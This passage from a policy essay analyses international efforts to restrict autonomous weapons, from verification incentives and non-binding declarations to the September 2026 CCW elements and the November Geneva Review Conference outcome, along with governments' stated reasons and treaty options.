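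How much checking an agreement needs therefore depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If piloted drones can already do most of what the defender needs, secretly making them autonomous might gain the defender 5 instead of 30. The neighbour then needs only a 20 percent chance of catching the change (5/25), which spies, captured drones and sealed records might together provide. Quick detection also lowers the gain from cheating. But if autonomous drones could destroy the neighbour's army in one night, the gain might be 180, and the neighbour would need a 90 percent chance of discovering the change before the attack. No method available in 2026 comes close to that chance of detecting a software change on a small drone.

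## Mutual restraint under negotiation

No government can reliably tell what a rival's drone software will do, so governments have so far accepted mostly promises that require no inspections. The military powers have also become less willing to sign as promises have become more demanding.

### Promises without a treaty

The weakest commitment is a rule that a state sets for itself. Chinese and Russian officers can read Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon doesn't publish its reviews of individual weapons, so they can't tell how strictly it applies the rule or how often it waives a review. The United States can also rewrite the rule without consulting anyone, as it set out to do in June 2026. National rules may prevent accidents, but they give a rival little reason to hold back.

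The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 and asked other states to adopt similar rules. States that endorse it say they will test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. The first version, from February, included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, from November, left this out.

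The United States offered the declaration partly as an alternative to a treaty. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate binding rules. According to the outlet, the United States feared that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it.

Three summits on military AI produced similar texts. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a call for responsible use. About as many endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its 20 principles. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want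 to restrict themselves while their adversaries stayed free. Poor relations between Washington and its allies may also have reduced the number of signatories. Still, the two largest military powers declined to sign principles that were not binding and would have restricted them very little.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text used almost the same words. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

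The Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 promise. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president believes it and orders a launch. This would not break the Lima promise, because a person made the decision. The 2022 promise might have prevented the mistake, because it also covers the information used to make the decision.

The Lima statement was still notable, because China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. But the statement set up no further talks and defined none of its terms. When President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the public accounts were mainly about tariffs, rare earths and soybeans.

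### An incidents agreement for machines

Rivals could also agree on how their machines behave when they meet. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on an American-Soviet agreement of 1972. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and not stage mock attacks, but it did not limit the number of ships or their weapons. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

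A version for the border drones might require each side's patrol drones to stay two kilometres from the other's, turn away if they come closer, and never fire first at an unmanned aircraft. Each army would report any accident by hotline within an hour. Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 100 kilometres an hour, would cover those two kilometres in 36 seconds, which is enough time for software to turn them away and perhaps for an operator to notice.

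Such an agreement avoids the worst verification problem, since each side can see on radar whether the other's drones keep their distance, without inspecting their software. It would also directly address the danger of a flash war. But it would apply only in peacetime and would not limit how many drones either side builds. A government that uses dangerous encounters to pressure its neighbour would have little reason to sign.

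### What rivals agreed in September 2026

Of these forums, only the CCW was discussing binding rules for autonomous weapons with all the main military powers taking part. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2023, its experts' task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

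The experts agreed on those elements on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The fullest summary is an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. A weapon does not count if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. States should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. States remain responsible for what the weapons do.

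The border drones might well pass. Their army could set the area and time, and program them to attack only people who appear to be armed. It could not recall them, because they have no radio link, but it could argue that doing so was not feasible.

Several governments were disappointed. At a preparatory meeting that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final version no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The Red Cross wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the second ban had broad support but was also dropped.

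### The conference in Geneva

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets about every five years, opened on November 16 to decide what to do with the elements. Three proposals were on the table:

| | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
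| **Adopted** | An instrument that may or may not be binding | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their proposal named no weapon to ban, leaving that to the negotiations, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, tried to reach a compromise by allowing an extra year.

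On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. The conference never adopted one, so delegates carried on informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's report that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all its main provisions. Løvold describes how the text then changed:

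1. On Friday afternoon, states would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
2. This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. Finally the presumption disappeared.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
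4. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

The president announced the deal at 4:30. Some of this account is second-hand because the meeting was closed and Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But the adopted text matches the account's ending.

The word "negotiate" would have committed states to bargaining over an agreement. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept it. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" would have indicated that the agreement should forbid something. Under the adopted text, the experts will set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and consider whether it needs to be developed further. In 2028 they are to recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia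 or the United States can block it.

Løvold concludes that the two countries got what they wanted, which slightly overstates how well the United States did. It had asked for five years and a document that would definitely not be binding. The experts' task has also changed from listing elements to writing the instrument itself. But this was a small concession, because the United States had already said in a 2024 submission that the old mandate was meant to lead to an instrument. The experts will have only 20 days, fewer than under any of the three proposals.

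Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Blanchard lends her view some support, reporting that some officials value even non-binding texts because they influence behaviour. This argument would be more convincing if the technology were developing slowly, but armies will have two more years to build autonomous weapons and get used to relying on them before the experts report.

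### How large is the majority?

Most states want more than this, though the number depends on what they are asked. On October 29, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 countries voted to ask the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument". The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China was among the nine countries that abstained. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so some of the 163 may prefer guidelines.

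Fewer states favour a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the Geneva conference, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the figure at about 100. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. Campaigners also cite 130 countries, counting any that have signalled support for a treaty.

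The number of countries saying that the experts' draft was good enough to begin negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An August briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the supporters, barely half the membership. The majority for starting at once from that text was therefore narrower than the large majority for a treaty.

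### The reasons governments give

Governments in Geneva argue mostly about law. Russia said at the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for extra limits, and that each state should decide how to keep human control. Israel has long taken a similar view. In its November paper, the United States wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and repeated its argument that autonomy can spare civilians. The United States also argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification.

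Treaty supporters answer that general principles leave too much for each army to decide. New Zealand said that a binding instrument would set common obligations and last longer, and Austria feared a "myriad of national approaches". They also disagree with the United States, which wants more expert work on how the law applies before anyone commits to a treaty. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland argued in a 2025 working paper, on behalf of the 42 countries, that states could settle the remaining issues during the negotiations.

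China and India made mainly procedural arguments. China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but only on weapons defined so narrowly that hardly any army would want them. For example, they would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what their makers intended. India wanted more time for discussion, and it opposed creating parallel rules outside the CCW or stigmatising new technology.

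Hardly any state at the Geneva talks says openly that it needs autonomous weapons to deter its enemies, partly because the CCW deals with humanitarian law and not with the military balance. India came close when it asked others to remember that states "inhabit different security realities". Japan, citing its severe security environment, wrote in 2024 that rules would be effective only if all the countries with advanced technology took part. The plainest statement came from outside the talks in 2021, when a commission advising the US government opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty.

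Ukraine has the most urgent military reason to resist limits. In 2023 Fedorov, then a minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a "logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine still signed the A Coruña principles in 2026. Signing was consistent with Fedorov's view because the principles would not stop Ukraine from using such drones against an invader.

The pattern of support suggests that security matters more than states admit in their speeches. None of the seven states behind the treaty proposal has a hostile military power on its border. Stanciuc reports that two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. Most of these states face armed rivals nearby. Important exceptions include Pakistan, India's main rival, which has long called for a ban, and the Philippines, which has a maritime dispute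 with China and wants negotiations. A weaker state may prefer limits on everyone to an arms race it would lose.

### A treaty without the main military powers

After the conference, Løvold and other campaigners said that states wanting binding rules should now look outside the CCW. At the September meeting, Panama had raised another possibility, Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so Russia could probably still block it.

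The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. States could also hold their own conference, as they did for the Ottawa landmine treaty.

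Supporters of a negotiated treaty expect it to change behaviour even among states that stay out. It would give armies and manufacturers a shared definition of what is forbidden and could discourage banks and suppliers from backing the weapons. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, offers some evidence. The United States never joined, but in 2016 its last manufacturer of the weapons stopped making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

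The same treaty also supports the sceptics. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, when ordinary shells were running short. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Disapproval probably discouraged production while the weapon seemed unnecessary, but had much less effect once a war made it useful. Armies already want autonomous drones more than they wanted cluster munitions in 2016.

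A protocol or treaty binds only the states that join it, and even the blinding laser protocol has only 111 of the CCW's 128 members. Singapore told the September meeting that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Moving the talks elsewhere could also weaken the CCW, which those states do attend. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving them for this reason. Russia also called other forums counterproductive, but it blocks binding rules inside the CCW, so following its advice would leave no binding rules at all.

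How much a state risks by joining the treaty depends on where it is. New Zealand could give up person-hunting drones with hardly any danger, and its signature might help make the weapons less acceptable. Estonia would be giving up a weapon that Russia keeps, less than two years after it left the landmine treaty largely to avoid that disadvantage. So that it wouldn't disarm alone, Estonia could agree to be bound only once Russia joined. But Russia could then keep the treaty from ever applying on their border by refusing to join, much as it stopped the negotiations in Geneva.
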